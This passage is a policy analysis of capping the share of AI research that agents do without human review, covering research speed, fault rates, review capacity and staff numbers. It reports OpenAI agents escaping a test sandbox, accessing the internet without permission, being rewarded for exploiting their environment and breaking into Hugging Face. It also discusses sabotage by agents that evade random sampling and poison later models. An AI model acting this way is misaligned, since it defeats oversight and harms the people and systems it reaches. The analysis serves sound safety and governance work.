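The lab breaches the cap on five of the ten measures, but the review needed to comply would be more useful for some measures than for others. Reviewing experiments that use 10 units of compute could mean studying a few of the agents' largest projects in depth. Reviewing 4,000 settings at one minute each would take about 67 hours a month, and a minute is rarely long enough to work out why an agent chose a setting.

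## How the automated share relates to the speed of AI progress

A cap would slow AI progress only if agents' unreviewed work contributes to its speed. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the research has to wait for people or hardware, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### How much labour a cap permits

Effective research labour is the work of people and agents added together in human-equivalent hours. Suppose people do H hours of research, without help from AI, and nobody reviews what the agents do. If the cap, c, applies to the share of human-equivalent hours, the total can be at most

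H / (1 − c)

A 50% cap allows twice as much research as people do alone, a 75% cap four times as much, and a 90% cap ten times as much. People in the example lab do 3,000 hours of research a week, so a 50% cap would limit the lab to 6,000 hours in total, however good its agents became.

A cap on hours worked limits how long the agents run instead. If an agent does the work of q human hours in each hour, the total can be at most

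H × (1 + q × c / (1 − c))

The example lab's agents take about 13 hours to do what a person does in one, so q is about 0.075. A 50% cap lets them run for 3,000 hours a week, which adds the equivalent of about 230 human hours. If later agents did ten human hours of work in each hour, the same 3,000 hours would add 30,000, and the lab's research labour would grow about tenfold with the automated share still at 50%.

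The table shows the most research labour each cap permits, as a multiple of what people do alone.

| Cap | On human-equivalent hours | On hours worked, q = 0.1 | On hours worked, q = 1 | On hours worked, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 31 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.9 | 10 | 91 |

Of the two, only the cap on human-equivalent hours stops better agents from adding more labour to the research that produces their successors, and only if the estimates of those hours keep up with the agents. If an agency credits a certain kind of job with eight human hours, and a new model finds a much better solution than the old one did, the job still counts as eight hours.

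The ceiling also rises with the amount of human work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a lab under a fixed 50% cap could double or triple its unreviewed agent work every year.

Under a cap on unreviewed work, reviewing AI work raises the limit on total research faster than hiring does, because reviewed work counts as if people had done it. Suppose people in the example lab spend half their 3,000 hours reviewing, and each hour of review covers work that would have taken a person five hours. Their own 1,500 hours of work and the 7,500 hours they review then count as 9,000 hours of human work. A 50% cap permits another 9,000 unreviewed hours, so the total is 18,000, six times what people could do alone. If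 they skimmed the work twice as fast, the total would be 33,000. How much a cap slows research therefore depends heavily on what counts as review.

### Work that has to happen in order

Extra labour does not speed up every part of research. Suppose a test of the training-data filter takes ten days: six to write and debug the code, three for the training run, and one for a person to interpret the results. If agents do the coding ten times as fast, the test takes 4.6 days, which is 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the test would still take four days.

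This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor k, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p / k)

With more agents, the lab could test many filters at once, but no single test would finish sooner. This matters when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the last one. If a review requirement adds a day for someone to read the agents' code before the training run, the test takes 5.6 days and the speedup falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

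Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to a whole field of research. His model divides research into many kinds of task, some done by machines and some by people, and assumes that a lab spends its budget where it helps most. In his main example, a third of the budget goes to machines at first and the slowest tasks hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law. If AI took over 25% of the tasks people do now and were infinitely good at them, progress per dollar would be at most 4 times as fast. At 90%, it could be 225 times as fast. The limit is

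1 / (2/3 × h)²

where h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. The square appears because automation helps twice: fewer tasks hold up the research, and the lab can move its whole budget to those that remain.

Jones's share, like Epoch AI's list, counts kinds of task rather than the amount of work. By his formula, a 50% cap on that share would allow progress to become up to 9 times as fast, because the cap would not limit how well or how often agents did the permitted tasks. Part of this gain needs no new automation, since progress would become 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do.

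It is unclear whether AI research has bottlenecks this strong. Jones bases his assumption partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study measured how much a project suffers when one person on it contributes little, and it did not look at machines. Jones also expects much larger gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research includes a lot of software design, but it also needs large experiments.

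### Compute and diminishing returns

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine labour with computing power:

speed of R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour and compute are both expressed as multiples of their earlier levels. If compute stays the same, doubling the labour makes R&D only about 1.5 times as fast. If people worked without AI and reviewed none of the agents' work, caps of 50%, 75% and 90% on human-equivalent hours would therefore limit the speedup from agents to about 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5 times. To double the speed of R&D, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much labour, with agents doing about 72% of the total.

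A cap on labour does not limit compute growth. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while labour reached 3.5 times its earlier level, R&D would be 5.1 times as fast. If a 50% cap held labour at twice its earlier level, R&D would still be about 3.7 times as fast.

The formula assumes that a lab can partly make up for scarce compute with more labour. If it can't, because each new idea needs a large experiment, extra agents add little and a cap on their work slows progress only slightly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this by looking at how labs respond to changes in relative prices, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their findings were inconclusive.

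Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, while the labs' total research effort has roughly tripled each year. Effort therefore had to grow rapidly just to keep progress steady. A one-off increase in labour would speed up research at first, but the effect would fade unless effort kept growing. Under a binding cap on human-equivalent hours, that growth would have to come from staff, compute or reviewed work.

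### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep accelerating even if a lab added no people or computing power. For this to happen, a better model has to increase research effort enough to produce algorithms that improve the next model by more than the first improvement. They calculate that this happens if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

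They put the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview is about 9% per point, or less if the reported gain is too high. But they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect of each point was probably rising.

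Under a binding cap on human-equivalent hours, a better model could not add unreviewed agent labour, so the part of this figure that comes from such labour would fall to zero. A better model could still help in other ways, such as by choosing experiments that make better use of the same compute. A cap on hours worked would get weaker as agents improved. With a 50% cap and agents that match people hour for hour, a 10% rise in agent productivity raises total labour by 5%. Once each agent-hour is worth ten human hours, the same improvement raises total labour by 9%.

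Even without a cap, AI progress might not keep accelerating. Agents may speed up only the parts of AI research where it is easy to check whether a change helped, such as making software run faster on a given chip. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, which ends when other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

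Outsiders might not be able to tell from the pace of progress alone whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), an AI developer can enter the self-amplifying stage before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. The share of research that AI agents carry out autonomously can't show whether the process sustains itself either, because that depends on how much each new model contributes to the next one.

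### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement of speed comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. The researchers used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the company's models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

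The unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no speedup by August.

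METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR thinks they could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

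The doubling may also be an overestimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists METR's reservations. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and training improves AI performance most readily on such tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

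METR gave almost no weight to the staff's reports of being about 12 times as productive, partly because the staff had put little effort into their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the earlier claim of 4 times, taken literally, would mean that AI helped as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tripled the speed of their work but multiplied its value by only 1.4 to 2.

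Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under these assumptions, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which makes R&D about 1.8 times as fast.

This is close to METR's figure, but it assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, Kwa's method implies that researchers produce 1.8 to 2.1 times as much as before, and that R&D is only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

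### Anthropic's own threshold

This relationship matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company compares one year's progress with what it would expect in two years without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The threshold can also be met before such a doubling happens, if the company expects it.

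For most of 2026, Anthropic placed itself below the threshold. In April it said that the acceleration due to AI was well short of a sustained doubling. In its August risk report it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 it estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. METR reviewed the unredacted August report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

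On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model. Anthropic has not published the forecasts it relied on or said which future models it has in mind.

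The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter in practice when METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. METR and Anthropic largely agree that progress has sped up, partly because of AI. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### A test of open-ended research

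Agents may greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Princeton University, with partners including the UK's AI Security Institute. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and additional computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

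The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. Within a day they gave up their most ambitious goals, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When an AI reviewer pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their papers. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

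Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first ideas. Newer models, or different software around the models, might do better.

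The result fits Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, where agents did far better than people at a problem with a scoring rubric. If progress depends on research without such a score, Amdahl's law suggests that the work left to people will limit the overall speed. But the agents' poor judgement matters much less if companies can get most of their progress from problems with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this route leads to explosive progress. METR's finding suggests that it can at least make progress much faster, although the index METR used also favours problems with a clear score.

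### Share and speed at one company

Much of the speedup in Anthropic's AI R&D seems to have come from AI helping people with work they still directed. The faster trend began in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026. By August it led 26%. If the other 74% had been ordinary human work, the company would have had 1.35 times as much labour, and by Kwa's formula its R&D would have been only about 1.2 times as fast. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions.

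A cap on fully autonomous research would probably have done little to prevent this acceleration. A cap on unreviewed work might have done more, because people can direct an agent without checking what it produces. The difference depends on how much of the agents' work people reviewed, which Anthropic has not published. METR expects fully autonomous contributions to become more important soon, which could strengthen the link between the automated share and the speed of progress.

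Data from one company cannot show what would have happened with a lower share. Anthropic's models, staff and methods all changed during the same year, and there is no otherwise identical company that kept agents out of its research to compare it with. Other companies may also have different bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published how quickly its models have improved at predicting text during the first stage of training, and has asked other companies to do the same. This would help outsiders compare the pace of progress, but they would still need each company's autonomous share, measured in the same way.

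An experiment inside a company would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would show how far each can replace the other. They expect this to be expensive and mention two cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. To test a cap directly, a company could require randomly chosen teams to review more of their agents' work and measure how much their research slowed down.

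## How the automated share relates to sabotage, error and lost understanding

A cap that didn't slow research could still be worthwhile if it meant that fewer faults went unnoticed or that people could still understand the work. However, the automated share is only loosely related to how many faults go unnoticed and how well people understand the work.

### The number of unreviewed tasks

Suppose each unreviewed task independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault among n tasks is then 1 − 0.999^n.

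| Tasks a month | Unreviewed share | Unreviewed tasks | Chance of at least one serious fault | Average number of serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 98% | 4 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 18% | 0.2 |

Halving the automated share lowers the chance of a serious fault if a lab's output stays the same. But if a lab cuts its share from 20% to 10% while growing to 20,000 tasks, that chance rises from 33% to near certainty. The lab would need a 1% cap to keep it at 33%.

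The 0.1% figure is invented, and a realistic one would be hard to find. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. The rate may also change. If better agents made serious mistakes a tenth as often, 4,000 unreviewed tasks would carry the same 33% risk that 400 carry at the 0.1% rate.

Reviewed work contains faults too. Suppose agents do all 1,000 tasks, with an average of one serious fault per 1,000, and reviewers catch half of the faults in the work they review. With 400 tasks unreviewed, an average of 0.7 faults get through, 0.4 in the unreviewed work and 0.3 in the rest. With 200 unreviewed, the average is 0.6, so halving the unreviewed share removes only a seventh of the faults. Even that gain disappears if the reviewers have to read a third more tasks in the same time and so catch 37.5% of the faults instead of 50%. This is plausible,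 since reviewers of open-source code already leave fewer comments per line as output grows.

### Faults that copies of a model share

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its tasks. The average is still one serious mistake per thousand tasks, but the chance of at least one is 5.0% with 400 unreviewed tasks and 4.9% with 200. A flawed model would make about eight serious mistakes in 400 tasks, or four in 200. Halving the share therefore limits the damage but barely changes the chance that there is any. To halve that chance, the lab would have to leave only about 34 tasks unreviewed.

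Shared faults are at least easier to discover, because finding one case alerts people to the others. If people read 300 tasks chosen at random and notice half of the mistakes in them, they have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. That chance is almost the same whether the lab completed 1,000 tasks that month or 20,000. Reading 300 out of 20,000 leaves 98.5% of the work unreviewed, which would breach almost any cap, but it would probably expose this flaw.

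Random sampling works less well against deliberate sabotage, since an agent that could tell which tasks people read might behave well only on those. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same blind spots, which is a good reason not to count its approval as human review.

### What the unreviewed work can affect

Agents can do far more harm in some tasks than in others. Agents with goals of their own could spoil experiments, poison the training of later models, or fail to report harmful behaviour when a company uses them to judge other models, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* points out. An agent might need only a few tasks to do any of this. Honest mistakes in the same tasks are also expensive. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that reaches a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that fixing it means training the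 model again.

Suppose 395 of a lab's 400 unreviewed tasks each month are routine edits, where a serious fault takes one day to repair. The other five change how the next model learns, and a serious fault in one of them takes 1,000 days to repair. At one serious fault per thousand tasks, the expected repair time is about 5.4 days a month, of which 5 come from the five training changes. If people review 200 of the routine edits and catch every fault, the lab's automated share falls from 40% to 20%, but expected repair time falls by only 0.2 days. If they review the five training changes instead, it falls by 5 days and the share is still 39.5%.

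A regulator could weight each task by the harm a fault in it would do. If five of the lab's 600 reviewed tasks are also training changes, its weighted automated share is 49%. Reviewing the 200 routine edits would lower this only to 47%, while reviewing the five unreviewed training changes would lower it to less than 4%. But a regulator who could identify those five tasks reliably enough to weight them could instead require people to review them.

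The weights would also need regular revision. Chan and colleagues expect faster progress to raise the stakes of individual decisions, because choosing to develop the next model could bring a larger jump in capability than it does today. Under a constant cap, agents could then make the same proportion of decisions without review, even though each decision could do more harm.

The purpose of a task also doesn't always show how dangerous it is. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* describes how agents could compromise a company's development servers, so that staff no longer know what code is running on them. It compares this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. An agent could get the chance to do this during routine maintenance, which any sensible weighting of tasks would rank near the bottom.

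### A weak model at 90% and a strong one at 5%

Sabotage also requires ability. A weak model might do 900 of a lab's 1,000 tasks without review, while a strong model might do only 50. In the worst case, both attempt sabotage in every unreviewed task. If the weak model gets past the lab's other checks once in 100,000 attempts and the strong one once in ten, the chance of at least one success is 0.9% for the weak model and 99.5% for the strong one. If the first failed attempt exposes the model, the chances fall to 0.001% and 10%, and the number of unreviewed tasks no longer matters.

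The strong model may make fewer accidental errors, however, because it is more capable. If the weak model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks and the strong model in 0.1%, the lab can expect nine serious mistakes from the weak model and 0.05 from the strong one. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how likely a model is to have goals of its own, and the automated share has no bearing on that likelihood.

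The nine-month rule would limit capability directly, by keeping the newest models out of research. AI Futures Project also gives a case in which slowing down would probably help but would not be the best response. In this case, a company catches its model trying to give the next model its own goals instead of the ones people chose. The company should withdraw the model until the company has good safeguards. A share cap would let it keep using the model up to the limit, but a ceiling on risk would give it a reason to stop.

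*Bare Minimum Mitigations* predicts dangers including sabotage by the time a lab would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. This threshold is an amount of automation, not a share of research done autonomously, so a lab could reach it while people reviewed everything the agents did.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed about a month and a half earlier that agents were using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff decided the test did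 not need to stop.

Probably no measure of the share would have given a warning. The agents were being tested, and nobody was going to use their answers as research results, so a regulator would probably leave the test attempts out of the count. The share would then have been the same with or without the break-in. If the attempts did count, the share would have risen whenever OpenAI ran a large test, even a harmless one.

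People saw some of the warning signs and let the work continue. Under a loose standard of review, that decision could have been enough for the agents' activity to count as reviewed.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Its investigation also found evidence that training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent copied the answer from the program it was meant to recreate, and the scoring system counted this as a success.

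Training that rewards a habit can pass it to every copy of the resulting model, so all the copies can share a fault. Agents can also affect one another through what they leave behind. In a separate test, another OpenAI model found and used access credentials from earlier agents' activity. Switching between suppliers might not make faults independent, because Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

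A cap might have helped indirectly if it had led OpenAI to have people read a random sample of the agents' graded attempts, because someone might then have noticed the rewards for misbehaviour before July. But the benefit would have come from which attempts people read and how they responded. The account of the early warnings rests on OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

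### What AI researchers think of fixed limits

Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also worried about the gap between a measurable limit and the danger it is meant to address. The study covered 25 researchers, interviewed in August and September 2025, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in the survey's chart who rated it a serious or primary risk.

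The interviewers asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Opinion was split. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit worried that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. This objection applies fully to a share cap, because a precise percentage on a stated measure is about as concrete as a red line can be. For example, a lab could halve its automated share by reviewing 200 routine edits and barely reduce the risk.

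Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a fixed limit imposed too early would obstruct useful work. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. But a former researcher at a frontier company saw merit in crude rules, and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

One of the better arguments for a cap is that it can begin while people still disagree about whether to fear sabotage, ordinary mistakes or an unaccountable company, since human review could help with each of them. The interviews suggest that such disagreement is common. Adaptation lag, meaning that institutions and human understanding fall behind the technology, came up in 17 of them and concentration of power in six. A ceiling on risk, by contrast, works only if assessors can estimate the chance of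 a catastrophe, and IFP's thresholds require experts to identify dangerous research activities in advance. However, agreement on a cap would not make it effective against all these dangers, and a lab that met it could overestimate its own safety.

The survey can't show how common these views are. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some came through personal contacts or recommendations. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude helped to classify the answers. The interviews also took place before agents took over much of the work at frontier companies, and the questions were about red lines in general, not a cap on the autonomous share.

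### Whether a cap keeps people skilled

Another argument for a cap is that people who still do part of the research will be better at noticing when something is wrong. The evidence comes mostly from software development. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the entire solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

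The developers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, plausibly because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups were small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more.

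The experiment shows that people learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this distinction. A lab's senior researchers might therefore remain good at catching faults for years while new staff never become good at it. But the paper also notes that even a professional is still forming a skill when working with an unfamiliar library, and senior researchers have to learn their company's new systems, which agents may have built.

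A second experiment bears more directly on review. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject each change. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group's better starting code gave it little advantage. Among students whose first version was equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension.

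With the agent, novices also submitted code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood less of it, so a manager who looked only at the finished work could not have told the two groups apart. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though accepting them may not have been the cause. The study tested students on one small project with a model that was already old in 2026, and experienced researchers might review edits more carefully.

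Working developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they used AI, they had less control over the design of their code and lost track of its purpose more often. They also reported stepping through code with a debugger less often, but finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. The survey covers what developers say they do, so it does not contradict the quiz results on how well people can find errors.

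There is little evidence from inside the labs beyond testimony. Bodkin and colleagues cite Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, who wrote that when models drive the research, people are becoming both less able and less willing to treat it as truly their own.

A cap on unreviewed work would protect skill only if people stayed closely involved in the rest. A lab could meet a 20% cap by having agents write everything while people approved 80% of it, much as the students approved their agent's edits. Requiring researchers to do a minimum amount of work without agents would be a better way to keep them in practice. This would take more time than review, though, and nobody has tested how much practice is enough.

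### How few people could run a lab

A cap also ties the amount of automation to the number of staff. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks inside or outside the company. Employees can act as a check by objecting, refusing or telling outsiders. More than a thousand employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which was possible because AI companies still employed that many people.

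Suppose a lab produces 100,000 human-equivalent hours of research a month, which without AI would take 625 people working 160 hours each. The table shows the smallest staff the lab would need to meet each cap. The last column assumes that people do no research of their own and that each hour of review covers five hours of agents' work.

| Cap on human-equivalent hours | Staff needed if people do the rest themselves | Staff needed if people only review |
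|---|---|---|
| 50% | 313 | 63 |
| 75% | 157 | 32 |
| 90% | 63 | 13 |
| 95% | 32 | 7 |

Without a cap, the number of people a lab needs for its AI research could be close to zero. A 50% cap would keep a substantial number of people involved, even if they only reviewed the agents' work. With a cap of 90% or more, the lab could need only a group small enough for the head of the lab to choose personally, and faster review would shrink the group further.

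However, thirty-two reviewers with no power to stop a release are a weak check on the person who can order it. A cap also does nothing to prevent power from concentrating in a few companies, and might even encourage it. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that the first company to automate its research would gain permanent control over AI development. A share cap allows the company with the most researchers to run the most unreviewed agent work, so a rich company could buy a larger allowance by hiring its rivals' staff.

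## Setting the cap and changing it over time

The percentage a regulator picks determines whether a cap keeps hundreds of people in a lab's research or only a handful. The regulator could set the cap at today's share, derive it from a tolerable speed of AI progress, or base it on how much work people can review.

### Freezing today's level

Freezing the share at its current level requires no theory of how automation affects safety, and nobody has to work differently on the first day. But the resulting cap depends heavily on the date of the freeze. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August, a rise of about four percentage points a month. A freeze in February would have ruled out almost all the AI-led research at the company that a freeze in August would have allowed.

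A freeze could soon become very restrictive. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The trend may not hold, but if it does, a lab frozen at 26% would have to leave most of the work its agents could do undone or give it to people.

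A person still supervises and approves work at the level of automation that the 26% describes, so the figure is also not a share of unreviewed work. A regulator who wanted to freeze the share of unreviewed work would have to measure it first, and a lab that knew the measurement date in advance would have a reason to automate more before then.

If each company kept its own level, the freeze would penalize cautious companies. A lab that reviewed 95% of its work could never let more than 5% go unreviewed, while a careless rival could continue to leave 60% unreviewed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which contains IFP's plan for thresholds, says any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A single level for the whole industry would meet that test better, but somebody would still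 have to choose it.

### Working back from a tolerable speed

A regulator could decide how fast AI may improve and then calculate which cap would hold it to that speed. Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in the cybersecurity abilities of frontier models. In the most worrying scenarios that Fist and colleagues describe, such jumps come every week or every day, which gives an idea of what would be too fast.

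Suppose a regulator wants to keep a lab's R&D to at most 1.5 times its earlier speed. The formula Kwa uses to combine labour and compute implies that a cap of about 50% on human-equivalent hours would achieve this if the lab's staff and compute stayed the same. If its compute doubled, the cap would have to be about 16%. If its compute grew by a factor of 2.5, even a ban on unreviewed work would not be enough, because the extra compute alone would make R&D slightly more than 1.5 times as fast. A regulator who cares mainly about speed would therefore have to limit compute as well.

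Speed is also hard to measure. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Under a limit of 1.5 times, whether Anthropic was in breach would depend on the choice of analysis.

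### Working from review capacity

Review capacity is easier to observe. Suppose a lab's reviewers have 2,000 hours a week and need two hours to check each agent contribution, so they can check 1,000 a week. If agents produce 4,000 contributions a week and people produce another 1,000, then 3,000 agent contributions go unreviewed, or 60% of the total.

A 25% cap would allow only 1,250 unreviewed contributions. The lab could review the agents' other 2,750, which would take 5,500 hours a week, or it could have its agents produce less. If reviewers can check K contributions and people produce P of their own, the most that agents may produce under a cap c is

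N = (K + c × P) / (1 − c)

With K and P both at 1,000, a 25% cap limits the agents to about 1,667 contributions, 58% fewer than before. The table shows both ways of complying with each of several caps.

| Cap | Weekly review hours needed at current agent output | Weekly agent contributions allowed with current reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 25% | 5,500 | 1,667 |
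| 10% | 7,000 | 1,222 |
| 0% | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The 25% cap requires 3,500 more review hours, or nearly 120 more reviewers if each can read carefully for 30 hours a week. The lab could instead move its own researchers to reviewing, but that would reduce the total number of contributions. If a contribution takes a person ten hours, the lab would have to move about 3,700 hours of researchers' time to reviewing, and people's contributions would fall from 1,000 to about 630.

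Review also has to grow with the agents' output. Under a 25% cap, people must check three quarters of any additional contributions, so each one adds an average of 1.5 hours of review. If the agents' output doubled to 8,000, the lab would need 11,500 review hours a week.

The weak point is the assumption that each review takes two hours. If reviewers took 44 minutes, the same staff could check 2,750 contributions, and the lab would meet the 25% cap without hiring anyone. A regulator would need evidence of how long an adequate review takes. It could perhaps get this by planting known faults and recording how many of them reviewers catch at different speeds.

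Review capacity is still the best of these starting points, because it concerns unchecked work directly and shows how much review each percentage would require. But it can't establish how much unchecked work is safe, because that depends on the agents, which change with every new model.

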